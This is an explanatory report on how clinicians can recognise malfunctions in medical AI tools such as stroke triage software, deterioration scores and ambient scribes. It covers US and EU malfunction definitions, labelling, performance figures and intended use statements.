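# What clinicians need to be told about a medical AI system to recognise when it malfunctions

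## Clinical AI tools and the documents that come with them

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, including sorting scans, predicting which patients will get worse and writing notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these tools as medical devices, and it calls a product an AI-enabled device when at least one of its medical functions depends on a model. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data. Most such tools leave the decision to a person. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) in Medical Devices* (2020), a briefing for an advisory committee, described most systems then in design as decision support, with a clinician overseeing the result. Overseeing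 a tool includes noticing when it goes wrong, and what a clinician can notice depends first on what the tool shows them.

### What the clinician sees

A triage device for brain scans reorders the queue of examinations that radiologists work through. In stroke care, a long wait can leave a patient ineligible for the standard clot-dissolving drug, which doctors may give only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. Annalise Enterprise, which FDA (2026) cleared in March for the Australian company Harrison-AI, analyses CT scans of the brain for signs of an acute infarct, an area of tissue that has died from lack of blood. When the software finds such signs, it notifies the hospital's imaging system and the scan moves up the queue. In the company's bench test on 277 positive cases, this took about 82 seconds.

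The radiologist sees the notification and the reordered queue, and can preview the images in a viewer that Harrison-AI does not offer for diagnosis. The software does not mark where in the brain the problem might be, and it does not move scans it has not flagged. The federal regulation on triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, requires most of this. Under the regulation, such a device does not mark a location in the image or remove cases from the queue, and it runs in parallel with the ordinary reading of every scan.

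Some triage devices show the clinician even less. Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which FDA (2025) cleared for the Canadian company mlHealth 360, checks for bleeding inside the skull and has no user interface. It sends its finding to another supplier's worklist program, and mlHealth 360 leaves the display of that finding to "the user's own discretion".

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, offers a deterioration score called the Epic Deterioration Index, which appears in the patient's record. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a higher predicted risk that the patient will need a rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiopulmonary arrest, or die in hospital. At Stanford Hospital, the setting of *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes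 from 31 clinical measures. When it reaches 65, an automated alert tells the patient's nurse and physician to hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist. The index uses a form of regression, which is much simpler than the neural network in Annalise Enterprise, but users can't tell this from the screen.

Scores that look alike can also differ in how much warning they give. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters. At its high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median of one hour's warning. NEWS, a points score that staff can work out without a computer, gave eight hours, and a machine-learning model called eCART gave eleven.

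Some language models draft text for the clinician to read and correct. An ambient scribe, for example, records a consultation and drafts the note. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, another Stanford study, emergency physicians recorded the conversation on a phone app that runs Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Within minutes, the software drafted four sections of the note: the history of the present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan.

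An AI scribe's draft is an interpretation of what the tool heard, though it can look like a transcript. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how the tool captures sound, converts it to digital data, turns the data into text and reshapes the text into a clinical note. Ordinary dictation software stops at the text. Because a scribe also interprets, it can leave out details, credit a remark to the wrong person or invent content. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* makes this point when it warns readers not to judge new scribes by studies of older speech recognition.

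### Who makes, buys, configures and uses a tool

The maker of a clinical AI tool is often a specialist company such as Harrison-AI, whose software a hospital buys and connects to its imaging systems. It can also be the company that supplies the hospital's patient record system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic, one such company, held 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025. Epic trains its prediction models on data from a small number of hospitals, and its customers use them unchanged or adapt them to local conditions.

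Some hospitals build their own tools. Singapore General Hospital built its scribe, Note Buddy, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* covers its first months in outpatient clinics. The finished tool has no outside manufacturer to supply instructions, so whatever clinicians learn about it comes from their own institution. A doctor with a Tamil-speaking patient, for instance, would want to know that Note Buddy supports five languages but that the researchers observed consultations in only three of them.

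Someone has to configure the tool between purchase and use. FDA's draft guidance lists settings a user may be able to change, including visual overlays, software inputs and alert thresholds. A setting may apply to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network, and the person who chooses it may be a clinician, an administrator or even a patient. Stanford, for example, chose its threshold of 65 after testing the index on 6,232 of its own patients. A nurse who changes jobs may therefore find the same index set to a different threshold.

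The FDA uses "user" broadly, to include everyone who interprets the device's output, everyone who installs or maintains the device, and the administrators who decide how it fits into care. The corresponding term in the European Union's AI Act is "deployer", which *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* takes to mean the hospital or the doctor. These people do different jobs and do not all receive the same documents.

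### The documents

In US law, labelling means all the written, printed or graphic matter on a device or accompanying it, including the instructions for use. There are other documents as well, and the clinician using the device is the main reader of only one of all these documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Who normally has it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing submission | Manufacturer | The regulator | Test results, risk analysis, proposed labelling |
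| Instructions for use | Manufacturer | The buyer, and any clinician who opens them | Intended use, operation, warnings, limitations, performance |
| Public regulatory summary | Manufacturer; FDA publishes it | Anyone who looks it up | Indications for use, comparison with an older device, main test results |
| Model card | Manufacturer, if it chooses | Readers of the labelling or summary that contains it | A short account of purpose, data, performance and limitations |
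| On-screen text | Manufacturer, record or worklist supplier, hospital | The clinician at work | A flag, a score or a draft, sometimes with instructions or a link |

Most of the devices in this section reached the market through FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and FDA posts a public summary of the case. Harrison-AI's summary is 21 pages long, and many of those pages are about stroke care and the older device. The summary is useful to outsiders, but the company wrote it to establish equivalence, and a radiologist in the middle of a shift has little reason to look for it.

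The federal regulation for triage software requires the labelling to cover the intended patients, the intended users and their training, the compatible scanners, a detailed summary of the performance tests, and the situations in which the device may fail or perform below expectations. The manufacturer largely decides how much of this appears on screen. Harrison-AI put a link in the user interface of Annalise Enterprise to the full instructions, which include safety information, troubleshooting and performance data. FDA's non-binding draft guidance suggests going further, with on-screen information and alerts that give users what they need when and where they need it.

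Hospitals add their own material. Stanford's deterioration alert included local instructions for what the nurse and physician should do next. Physicians there who wanted to use the scribe could attend training sessions or read articles about it, and the scribe's note template included a statement that a clinician had reviewed the draft.

Safety engineers look to other ways of reducing risk before written information. In its 2020 briefing, FDA described three ways to reduce the risks that arise in use: make the design itself safe, build protective measures into the device, and, as a last resort, inform the user.

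### How the documents express performance

Counting a tool's errors requires a reference standard, which is a method for deciding the right answers. For Annalise Enterprise, two specialists judged each scan that went to expert review, and a third decided when they disagreed. For Scaida BrainCT-ICH, three neuroradiologists decided the right answers, and the most experienced of them broke ties.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a device flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged. FDA's summary for Scaida BrainCT-ICH gives a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7% on 294 scans. So the device missed about 13 of every 100 scans with a bleed and raised a false alarm on about 11 of every 100 without one, which the manufacturer considered acceptable performance.

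Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the device. Nearly 64% of the scans in the Scaida test showed a bleed, and in a hospital where bleeds are rarer, a smaller share of the flags will be right. Machine-learning researchers call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". The Stanford team explained its threshold by saying that a score of 65 "maximized precision and recall at 20%". By that account, about four in five alerts are for patients who do not go on to deteriorate, and the index gives no alert for about four in five of those who do.

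The operating point is the threshold at which a model's score becomes an alert. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. FDA's summary for Annalise Enterprise lists ten operating points, five for CT images in thin slices (up to 1.5 mm) and five for thicker ones. On thin slices, the lowest threshold gives a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 84.1% for infarcts, while the highest gives 84.5% and 93.1%. A hospital that switches from the lowest to the highest reduces false alarms from about 16 to about 7 per 100 infarct-free scans, but misses about five more of every 100 infarcts.

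Specificity also varies with slice thickness. At the lower of the two thresholds that appear in both lists, it is 91.4% on thin slices and 84.4% on thick ones, and at the higher it is 93.1% and 87.0%. A radiologist who does not know the threshold, or how the technicians acquired the images, cannot tell what rate of false alarms is normal. FDA's draft guidance accordingly asks manufacturers to explain in the labelling how end users can tell which operating point is in use.

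Clinicians also cannot assume that one product will perform like another. Harrison-AI compared its device with an older one in the same regulatory class, Rapid NCCT Stroke. The older device has a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 95.1% for a narrower finding, the blockage of a large artery.

None of these measures is easy to apply to a drafted note, which contains many statements and can be wrong in many ways. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, earlier evaluations relied mostly on surveys and interviews, and a few used automatic scores of how closely the draft resembled a reference text. A doctor can't use a similarity score for a whole note to identify which sentences may be wrong.

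### The argument for informing clinicians

Regulators, teachers and clinicians give much the same reason for supplying this information. FDA warns in its draft guidance that missing or unclear information can make it hard for users to understand "whether a device is not performing as expected". *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a joint syllabus from four professional societies, advises users to read the FDA labelling for a tool's cleared use and possible limitations. The cancer-care professionals interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* wanted their colleagues to understand how AI tools work, and their limits, so that they could detect the tools' errors.

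The reasoning has five premises. To illustrate them, suppose a hospital replaces a CT scanner, and its stroke triage device then flags half of infarcts, down from about 86%.

1. A malfunction is a departure from intended performance. The manufacturer claimed a sensitivity of 86%, and the device no longer comes near it. (The legal definition is more exact.)
2. The documents state that performance and its limits. The instructions for use contain the 86% and name the makes of scanner on which the manufacturer tested the device. The new scanner is of another make.
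3. The information reaches the clinician. The radiologist has read the figure and the list of scanners, or can find them quickly when something looks odd.
4. The clinician can tell a departure from an expected error. Even in good order this device misses 14 infarcts in every 100, and the radiologist recognises that the recent misses go beyond that.
5. The clinician reports it and someone acts. The radiologist tells the hospital or the manufacturer, and one of them corrects the fault or takes the device out of use.

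The conclusion that good labelling lets clinicians catch malfunctions depends on all five premises, because each one after the first covers a case that the previous one does not.

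## What counts as a malfunction

A radiologist needs a standard for judging whether a triage device is faulty. American and European law both base that standard mainly on the manufacturer's claims and intended use for the device. They differ on whether bad information from the manufacturer is itself a fault. This difference matters for AI tools because users can often learn a tool's limits only from the manufacturer.

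### The American and European definitions

In the US, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as the failure of a device "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended" (21 CFR 803.3(k)). The specifications include every claim in the labelling, and the intended performance refers to the use for which the manufacturer labels or markets the device.

This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "malfunction". If the instructions for a stroke tool claim a sensitivity of 90%, that figure is a performance specification, and the tool has malfunctioned if it finds only 70% of strokes, even if it hasn't crashed and its code hasn't changed. The word "include" also allows for specifications that appear nowhere in the labelling, such as those in a manufacturer's engineering files, which clinicians will rarely see.

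The definition supports a reporting system in which manufacturers must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The same regulation lists malfunction, inadequate design, labelling and user error separately among the ways a device can contribute to harm. US law can therefore treat poor labelling as a cause of injury without treating it as a malfunction.

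A neighbouring rule covers the surveillance that FDA can require after a product goes on sale. Its text as of August 2026, in eCFR's *How do you define the terms used in this part?*, counts any deviation from the performance specifications or the intended use as a "device failure". It also classes a serious health consequence as unforeseen if it occurs more often than anticipated. So US device law recognises that the rate of an event can be a problem, as well as the event itself.

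The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the word "malfunction" without defining it. Its main term is "incident", which covers any malfunction or deterioration of a device on the market, any undesirable side-effect, user errors caused by the device's ergonomic features, and "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". A second term, "device deficiency", covers similar ground, including inadequate information, but applies only to devices under clinical investigation, such as a stroke tool that a hospital is helping to trial.

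The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the EU's member states, has tried to fill the gap with non-binding guidance. According to its *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), a device malfunctions or deteriorates when it fails to achieve or maintain the performance its manufacturer intended, provided it is used according to the information supplied. The US wording has no such condition, though its reference to intended use has a partly similar effect. MDCG has since revised the document twice. The first revision added four questions (Al-Faruque, 2024, *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR*), and Kemp (2025, *UPDATED*) described the changes in the second as editorial.

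MDCG counts training material, sales material and statements, as well as the instructions for use, as information supplied by the manufacturer. Its examples of inadequate information are instructions with too little detail on maintenance, adjustment or calibration, and text that the intended user cannot readily understand. None of the examples concerns a missing performance figure or an undisclosed weakness in a model. The phrase "any inadequacy" is broad enough to cover both, but a hospital that wanted to report one would be relying on its own interpretation.

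### Bad results without a malfunction

A clinician can get a bad result from a tool that is in good order, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Category | What happens | Does the device fail its specifications? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error | The output is wrong, at a rate consistent with the stated performance | No |
| Out-of-scope use | Someone applies the tool to a patient, input or task outside its intended use | Usually not, since the claims do not extend that far |
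| User error | Someone misreads or mishandles a sound output | No |
| Drift | Patients, inputs or clinical practice change over time | Only if performance falls below a claim |
| Poor but correctly described device | The device performs badly, as its labelling states | No |

Researchers who study AI errors tend to use the word "error" more loosely than this. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a review of clinical trials, adopts a definition that covers any inaccurate output, even one consistent with expected performance. It distinguishes an error from a "failure mode", which is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. Unlike a single error, which may never happen again, a failure mode will keep producing errors, often with similar consequences. Clinicians can use the distinction by looking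 for something that the failed cases have in common.

European guidance calls the expected errors of in vitro diagnostics (tests on specimens such as blood) "expected erroneous results". According to the copy of MDCG's first revision published by Casus Consulting, manufacturers establish these results by comparison with the test's stated performance, and must document and quantify them in the product information. Software that reads brain scans is not an in vitro diagnostic, and the nearest term for devices of its kind in the 2023 guidance is "expected side-effect". That term means an unwanted effect in the patient's body, so it doesn't fit a wrong answer on a screen.

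User errors are harder to classify, because MDCG sorts them by cause. Errors caused by the device's ergonomic features, such as its alarms, menus or display scales, are incidents, while those caused by inattention, a lapse of memory or a lack of knowledge are not, although the manufacturer must still record them. With an AI tool, the same mistake can often fit either group. A nurse may misjudge a score because she does not know what it means, but she may not know because the screen never explains it.

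MDCG's examples of deterioration are all physical. Dust makes a sensor less accurate, ultraviolet light cracks a casing, and compression stockings lose their grip. A neural network does not wear out in this way, and its accuracy usually falls because the patients, scanners or staff habits have changed from those it was built for. This is called drift, and a tool can drift considerably without malfunctioning, as long as it still performs as claimed.

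A tool can also disappoint from the start. Doctors may reasonably find the many false alarms from Stanford's deterioration index exasperating, but an index that behaves as its users were led to expect is not malfunctioning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical triage product so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody would think to report it, because people do not ordinarily regard uselessness as a reportable fault.

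### Six hard cases

A tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss about ten of every hundred strokes, so a single miss does not contradict the claim. Nor does it show that the tool failed to "otherwise perform as intended", as the US definition puts it, because a manufacturer that publishes a sensitivity of 90% did not intend to sell a tool that finds every stroke. The definition contains no explicit exception for errors of this kind, and someone could argue that a tool meant to flag strokes malfunctions whenever it misses one, but that reading would make every imperfect device faulty from its first day.

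The kind of miss may still help clinicians recognise a malfunction. Kale and colleagues mention "inhuman errors", such as an AI tool's failure to detect a badly displaced fracture. An obvious miss lowers measured sensitivity by the same amount as a subtle one. A radiologist who sees the tool miss a large infarct has some reason to suspect a corrupted image or a wrong setting, even if the overall number of misses is unremarkable.

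A run of misses after a scanner upgrade is harder to classify because the AI software has not changed. The run could also be bad luck, and only a calculation can show how likely that is. Suppose sensitivity really has fallen well below 90%. If the labelling covers the upgraded scanner, the device no longer meets a claim, and under the US definition the cause doesn't matter. If the labelling lists compatible models but omits the upgraded one, the hospital has gone outside the instructions, and under MDCG's proviso there is no malfunction. If the labelling names the scanner's make but not its software version, either reading is possible. The radiologist sees the same missed strokes in every case, and can't tell which applies without the list of compatible scanners.

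If a manufacturer tested a tool only on adults and the instructions restrict it to adults, using it to read a child's scan is out-of-scope use, and a wrong result is no evidence of a malfunction. MDCG calls this "abnormal use" if it is deliberate, and gives the example of a doctor who makes a medical decision to use a device for an indication that is not in the instructions. But if the hospital's imaging system forwards every head scan automatically, the software may process a child's scan without anyone having decided that it should. That looks more like a user error, probably by whoever set up the forwarding.

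The answer changes if the instructions give no age range. The child's scan is then arguably within the intended use, and the manufacturer has left out something the radiologist needed to know. In Europe, there would be a good case for calling this an incident because the manufacturer's information was inadequate. In the US, to call it a malfunction, the radiologist would have to show that the device did not meet a claim made for it or fulfil its intended use, and one child's scan would hardly be enough.

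A tool that silently skips a scan is the easiest of the six cases to classify because it involves no probabilities. The manufacturer said the tool would analyse the scan, and it did not. Babic and colleagues found two real reports of this type about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely. In both, the system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, and the FDA's database lists both reports as malfunctions.

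A skipped scan is hard to notice because it looks the same in the reading queue as one that the tool analysed and found clear. The skip may also be deliberate. A manufacturer may design its software to reject images with slices above a certain thickness, in which case the skip is a limitation of the software rather than a malfunction. Either way, a radiologist who doesn't know about the limit and gets no message will wrongly conclude that the tool found the scan clear.

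The misread score comes from Babic and colleagues, who describe a tool that gives a patient's risk of diabetes in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it. Some statistical models produce log odds as standard, but most people cannot convert them to probabilities in their heads. A log odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and 0.4 means about 60%. A doctor who read 0.4 as 40% would wrongly conclude that the patient was more likely not to have diabetes, although the tool had calculated the score correctly.

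Babic and colleagues do not consider the algorithm in this example to be malfunctioning. Their view fits the US definition unless the labelling makes a claim about how easily users can read the score. In Europe, the answer depends on the cause of the error. Displaying log odds to people with no training in statistics is a mismatch between the device and its intended users, and MDCG treats errors caused by such a mismatch as incidents. An error caused only by the doctor's ignorance would not be an incident.

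One report in the same study shows that it can be unclear what counts as part of the device. A patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart analysis product, and later had serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been a false negative. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst's mistake, not the software, and Babic and colleagues conclude that the device did not cause the injury. That is right if the analyst was a user. But if the analyst's work was part of the product the hospital bought, the product did not perform as intended, even if the software worked correctly.

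The last case is a subgroup in which nobody measured performance. For example, one stroke patient in ten might have some feature, perhaps damage from an earlier stroke, that makes the tool less accurate. If the tool detects half of the strokes in this group and 94.4% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is 90%, as claimed. The labelling gives no figure for the smaller group, so the tool's very poor performance there doesn't contradict any specific claim.

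One could still argue that the tool fails to perform as intended, because its intended use includes these patients. The manufacturer could answer that it intended the tool to have 90% sensitivity overall, and that it does. The European rules offer a stronger argument, since the missing figure may itself be an inadequacy in the information. But someone would first have to discover the weakness, and a clinician who sees only a few such patients a year is unlikely to notice it.

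### How vague labelling protects a device

In most of these cases, whether the system has malfunctioned depends on what the manufacturer wrote about it, so a manufacturer can seemingly reduce its exposure by writing less. Suppose one label for a stroke tool claims a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and another says only that the tool helps staff to prioritise suspected strokes. If sensitivity then falls to 60% while specificity stays the same, the tool misses four times as many strokes as the first label implies, and by that label it has plainly malfunctioned. It still fits the second label, because it flags 60% of scans with a stroke and 10% of scans without one, which helps staff to prioritise.

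One reply is that the US definition still applies when a manufacturer makes no claims about its device's performance, because the device must also "otherwise perform as intended". This is correct about gross failure. A tool that flags none of the scans, or all of them, does not prioritise anything. Neither does a tool that flags half the scans with a stroke and half the scans without one, because a flag then gives no information about whether a scan shows a stroke.

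A fall from 90% to 60% is not gross failure in this sense, though, because the tool is still far better than chance. The fall would mean 30 more missed strokes in every hundred, which would matter greatly to patients, but the phrase "as intended" sets no minimum accuracy. A radiologist with only the second label could say that the tool seemed to be getting worse, but could not point to a standard it had failed to meet.

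Manufacturers gain less from vagueness than this comparison suggests. Their internal specifications still count under the US definition, so a company engineer, or an FDA inspector with access to the files, could identify a malfunction that the radiologist could not. Federal rules also require the labelling of triage software to include a test summary, so devices of that class could not carry the second label. In the EU, the vague label could itself be an incident, because the definition of an incident includes "any inadequacy" in the information.

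Vagueness about scope has the opposite effect. If the instructions list neither scanners nor an age range, the upgraded scanner and the child's scan are both arguably within the intended use, and failures on them count as malfunctions. A manufacturer that wanted as few failures as possible to count as malfunctions would therefore define its tool's scope precisely and its performance vaguely. The vaguer a label is about performance, the fewer failures clinicians can show to be malfunctions.

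Even an exact figure may commit a manufacturer to less than it appears to. Many documents report a test result, for example that the device found 90% of the strokes in a set of 300 scans. That result stays true however badly the device later performs in a hospital. The definition does not make clear whether such a statement is a claim about the device or only about the test. Reading it as a claim about the device is more sensible, since manufacturers publish test results so that buyers will expect similar performance. Labelling that stated the performance to expect in use, and under which conditions, would leave less room for dispute.

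### A definition built for single failures

Babic and colleagues see a more basic problem than labelling. FDA's system for reporting device problems was developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and they argue that it suits statistical tools poorly. A snapped implant is an event a surgeon can identify, but many problems with AI tools are not events and cannot be found in any single patient's record.

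Babic and colleagues' main example is a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out not to have it, whether the device malfunctioned has no answer for that one patient, because an 80% chance of disease is also a 20% chance of no disease. If the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients, and only 30 of them have the disease, it is inaccurate, since about 80 should have had it. They write that one might say the device is malfunctioning in this case, but the fault exists only at the level of the group.

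They make the same point about algorithmic stability, meaning that a device should give similar outputs for similar patients. For example, a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin would wrongly label benign moles as malignant more often in paler patients. A false alarm in one pale patient looks like any other, so to see the problem, someone has to compare at least two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way but got different answers.

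Babic and colleagues give two further examples, both forms of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. A diabetes tool trained on obese younger men may do worse on older men who are not obese, even if diabetes is just as common among them. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same measurements no longer indicate the same likelihood of disease. They point out that neither change counts as an adverse event, so FDA's reporting system does not cover either.

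The argument is convincing about the reporting system but less convincing about the definition. Nothing in section 803.3(k) requires a malfunction to be a single event. If the labelling claims that the device's probabilities are accurate, then the device that gave a probability of 80% when the true figure was 30% has failed to meet a claim, and so has a device whose sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60%. But individual cases prompt the reports, and nobody who files one can see the whole group of cases. The definition itself is inadequate where the labelling makes no relevant claim, as with the unmeasured subgroup or the inconsistent skin tool.

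Babic and colleagues suggest other ways to bring problems to light, without proposing a new definition of malfunction. Manufacturers would report regularly to FDA, perhaps every three months, on significant updates to their training data and substantial changes in the conditions of use. They would also check their devices for instability, partly by comparing pairs of similar patients, and assess performance in different demographic groups. The weak point, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge, is that the patients may change without the manufacturer's knowledge.

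A more radical option is to rely less on event reports. Babic and colleagues support an earlier proposal for a label, similar to the nutrition label on food, from which users would learn how to operate the device and whom the manufacturer had tested it on. Users can't tell from such a label that drift has happened, but it can help them recognise when the device may be unreliable. If a manufacturer had tested a diagnostic device only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor in California who read this on the label would know to be careful about using it on young black women.

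They think such labels would work better as part of a continuing exchange in which manufacturers supply updates, doctors train regularly, and regulators revise the labels. The hospital would have a larger role than it has now. It is the first to know when it has bought a new scanner or started to admit a different kind of patient, and unlike an individual radiologist, it holds the records of many patients.

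## Intended use statements and what they leave out

If a stroke tool misses a stroke on a child's scan, the tool may be faulty, or someone may have used it on a patient outside its scope. A clinician should be able to tell which from the intended use statement, a text of one line to a few paragraphs in which the manufacturer sets out what the device is for. Most of these statements for AI products in European radiology do not specify which patients the product is for.

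### Who decides what a device is for

In US law, a device's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling, normally the manufacturer (21 CFR 801.4, in eCFR's *Part 801—Labeling* as of June 2026). "Objective" means that outsiders can establish the intent from evidence, such as a claim in the labelling, an advertisement, a remark by a sales representative, the design of the product or the way the company distributes it. If a representative tells a radiologist that a triage tool can rule out a bleed, that remark is evidence of a wider intended use than the printed instructions state.

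The EU's term is "intended purpose", although the Medical Device Regulation also uses "intended use" with the same meaning, as *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) points out. The Regulation bases the intended purpose on what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, promotional material, sales statements and clinical evaluation. Advertising therefore counts in both the EU and the US, but it does not always match the regulatory documents. The same paper cites a review in which 13% of products were marketed as AI or machine learning, although their FDA clearances did not reflect this.

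The indications for use are narrower, and name the disease or condition, and the patients, for which the manufacturer supplies the device. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says that the intended purpose describes the effect of the device, while the indications describe the clinical condition it helps to diagnose, monitor or treat. Methinks CTA Stroke, for example, notifies hospital staff of suspected blockages in the arteries of the brain. Its indications cover adults over 21 with suspected acute stroke, according to Innolitics' *Methinks CTA Stroke*, a third-party copy of FDA data.

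### The six elements

The European definition does not list what a statement must contain, so manufacturers have to look in an annex of the Regulation and in international standards. ISO 14971:2019, on risk management for medical devices, lists six elements, and related ISO and IEC standards on usability and health software cover similar points. Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for the six elements in the statements of 139 radiology AI products with the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU. The third column of the table shows how many statements they found each element in.

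| Element | What it covers | Statements (of 139) | Out-of-scope use a clinician could recognise from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical indication | The disease or condition | 89 | Relying on a tool for bleeding to find a tumour |
| Body part | The organ or tissue in the image | 115 | Running a chest tool on the slice of lung at the top of an abdominal scan |
| Patient population | Age, health or condition | 29 | Using a tool for adults on a child |
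| User | Role, education and training | 81 | A junior doctor acting alone on a result meant for a radiologist |
| Use environment | Clinical setting and equipment | 24 | Using a screening tool on patients with symptoms, or with an unlisted scanner |
| Operating principle | Input, task, output and how to use the output | 116 | Treating an unflagged scan as clear when the tool only sorts the queue |

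A radiologist can check the patient's age and the body part against the request form in seconds. The environment takes longer to check because it includes equipment the radiologist may never see. Clinicians also have to check whether they are intended users themselves. If the statement restricted the tool to radiologists, an emergency doctor who got an alert on a phone would have a reason to wait, but only if the phone also showed the restriction.

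Each element of the statement also has to be specific. MHRA gives the example of a fictional AI product for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In its first attempt, the manufacturer says the product monitors the disease in "patients with diabetes". But the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, and nobody had shown that the model worked beyond that group.

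MHRA's improved version limits the tool to those patients, to the first stage of the disease, to optometrists trained in the software, and to one make of scanner running either of two versions of its operating system. It also gives a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least 88%. An optometrist would know not to use the tool on a patient who is 35 or who has type 1 diabetes. The statement still does not specify whether the optometrist works in the community or in a hospital, although MHRA treats these as different uses that need different evidence.

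When an intended use statement does not specify a patient population, MHRA assumes the largest possible population unless there is evidence to the contrary. The manufacturer then needs evidence that the product is safe and effective in everybody. This puts useful pressure on manufacturers, but a radiologist reading a child's scan still cannot tell whether anyone has tested the tool on children.

### What the audit found

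The 139 statements came from the companies. Manufacturers rarely publish these statements, although MHRA encourages them to, so in March 2022 van Leeuwen and colleagues asked the 87 vendors with products on AIforRadiology.com, a public database, to submit or confirm one for each product. By late September the researchers had 157 statements for 203 products, then removed duplicates and discontinued products. Three of the researchers scored the same 30 statements, agreed on their definitions and divided up the rest.

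Only seven statements contained all six elements. Another 22 contained five, 32 contained four, and 78, more than half, contained three or fewer, including one that contained none. Manufacturers described the software and the part of the body it analyses well, but described the patients and the surroundings poorly. The statements for 17 of the 18 triage tools named both the medical indication and the user, but only two named the patients. This gap is serious because, as the researchers note, an AI system is prone to bias if its training data did not represent the people it is used on.

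The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced an older directive in May 2021, but the statements written under it were no fuller on average. Those for the 32 products certified under the Regulation contained an average of 3.3 elements, the same as those for the 107 products still under the directive. The newer statements named users and patients more often, but the medical indication and the operating principle less often. The comparison is rough because only 32 products were certified under the Regulation.

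The researchers counted an element as present even when the wording was unclear, which may have made the statements look better than they are. The statements may also look worse than they are, because some vendors may have sent a shortened version and the vendors of 46 products sent nothing. The full instructions for some of these products may therefore specify the intended patients. Still, a radiologist who asked a company what its product was for would probably get something close to what the researchers got.

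Counting elements also misses bad drafting. One statement with full marks is for a tool that uses a brain MRI to classify patients as being at high or low risk of Alzheimer's dementia within 24 months. Users can add the results of a neuropsychological examination "performed no earlier than and no later than one month" from the scan. Some words have evidently dropped out, so a neurologist with results from six weeks before the scan could not tell whether they were acceptable.

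Fifty-six statements contained disclaimers, among which the researchers counted contraindications and warnings. In 13 of them, the disclaimer contradicted the product's claim. One chest X-ray tool lists suspected findings and shows where they are in the image, yet its statement rules out using it to diagnose patients or help decide how to manage them. Another tool measures breast density but, according to its statement, "is not an interpretive or diagnostic aid".

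Some of the 13 are debatable. Six use the phrase "not for diagnostic use", which accurately describes a triage tool and is confusing only beside a claim to help with diagnosis. Seven use the phrase "act per the standard of care", which is hardly a contradiction if the tool is only meant to add to ordinary care. The chest X-ray statement is worse, because it leaves the radiologist with a list of findings and no permitted use for it. Unlike a limitation, a disclaimer of this type does not identify any condition in which the tool performs badly, so it does not help clinicians recognise a fault.

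### What an absent flag means

The operating principle includes the tool's role, which determines what a clinician may conclude when the software finds nothing. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023), a preprint, covers 104 AI products for interpreting medical images, all cleared by FDA between January 2016 and October 2023, and sorts them by role. Triage tools made up 59% and tools for detection alone 19%. The rest helped with diagnosis, combined detection with diagnosis, or worked without a clinician.

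If a triage tool doesn't flag a scan, the scan may be normal, or the software may have missed something or skipped the scan. A radiologist reads every scan regardless, so the usual harm from a miss is delay.

A detection tool marks suspicious spots while the clinician reads the image. If there are no marks, the software found nothing above its threshold, and the clinician still has to search the whole image. A diagnosis tool gives a score or a category for a case, so a low score is the equivalent of no marks. A missing score suggests that the software did not run.

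An autonomous tool interprets the image by itself, and its negative result is the only reading the patient gets. A miss that would have delayed a triage patient's diagnosis may leave this patient undiagnosed. McNamara and colleagues found that FDA had cleared such tools for only one application.

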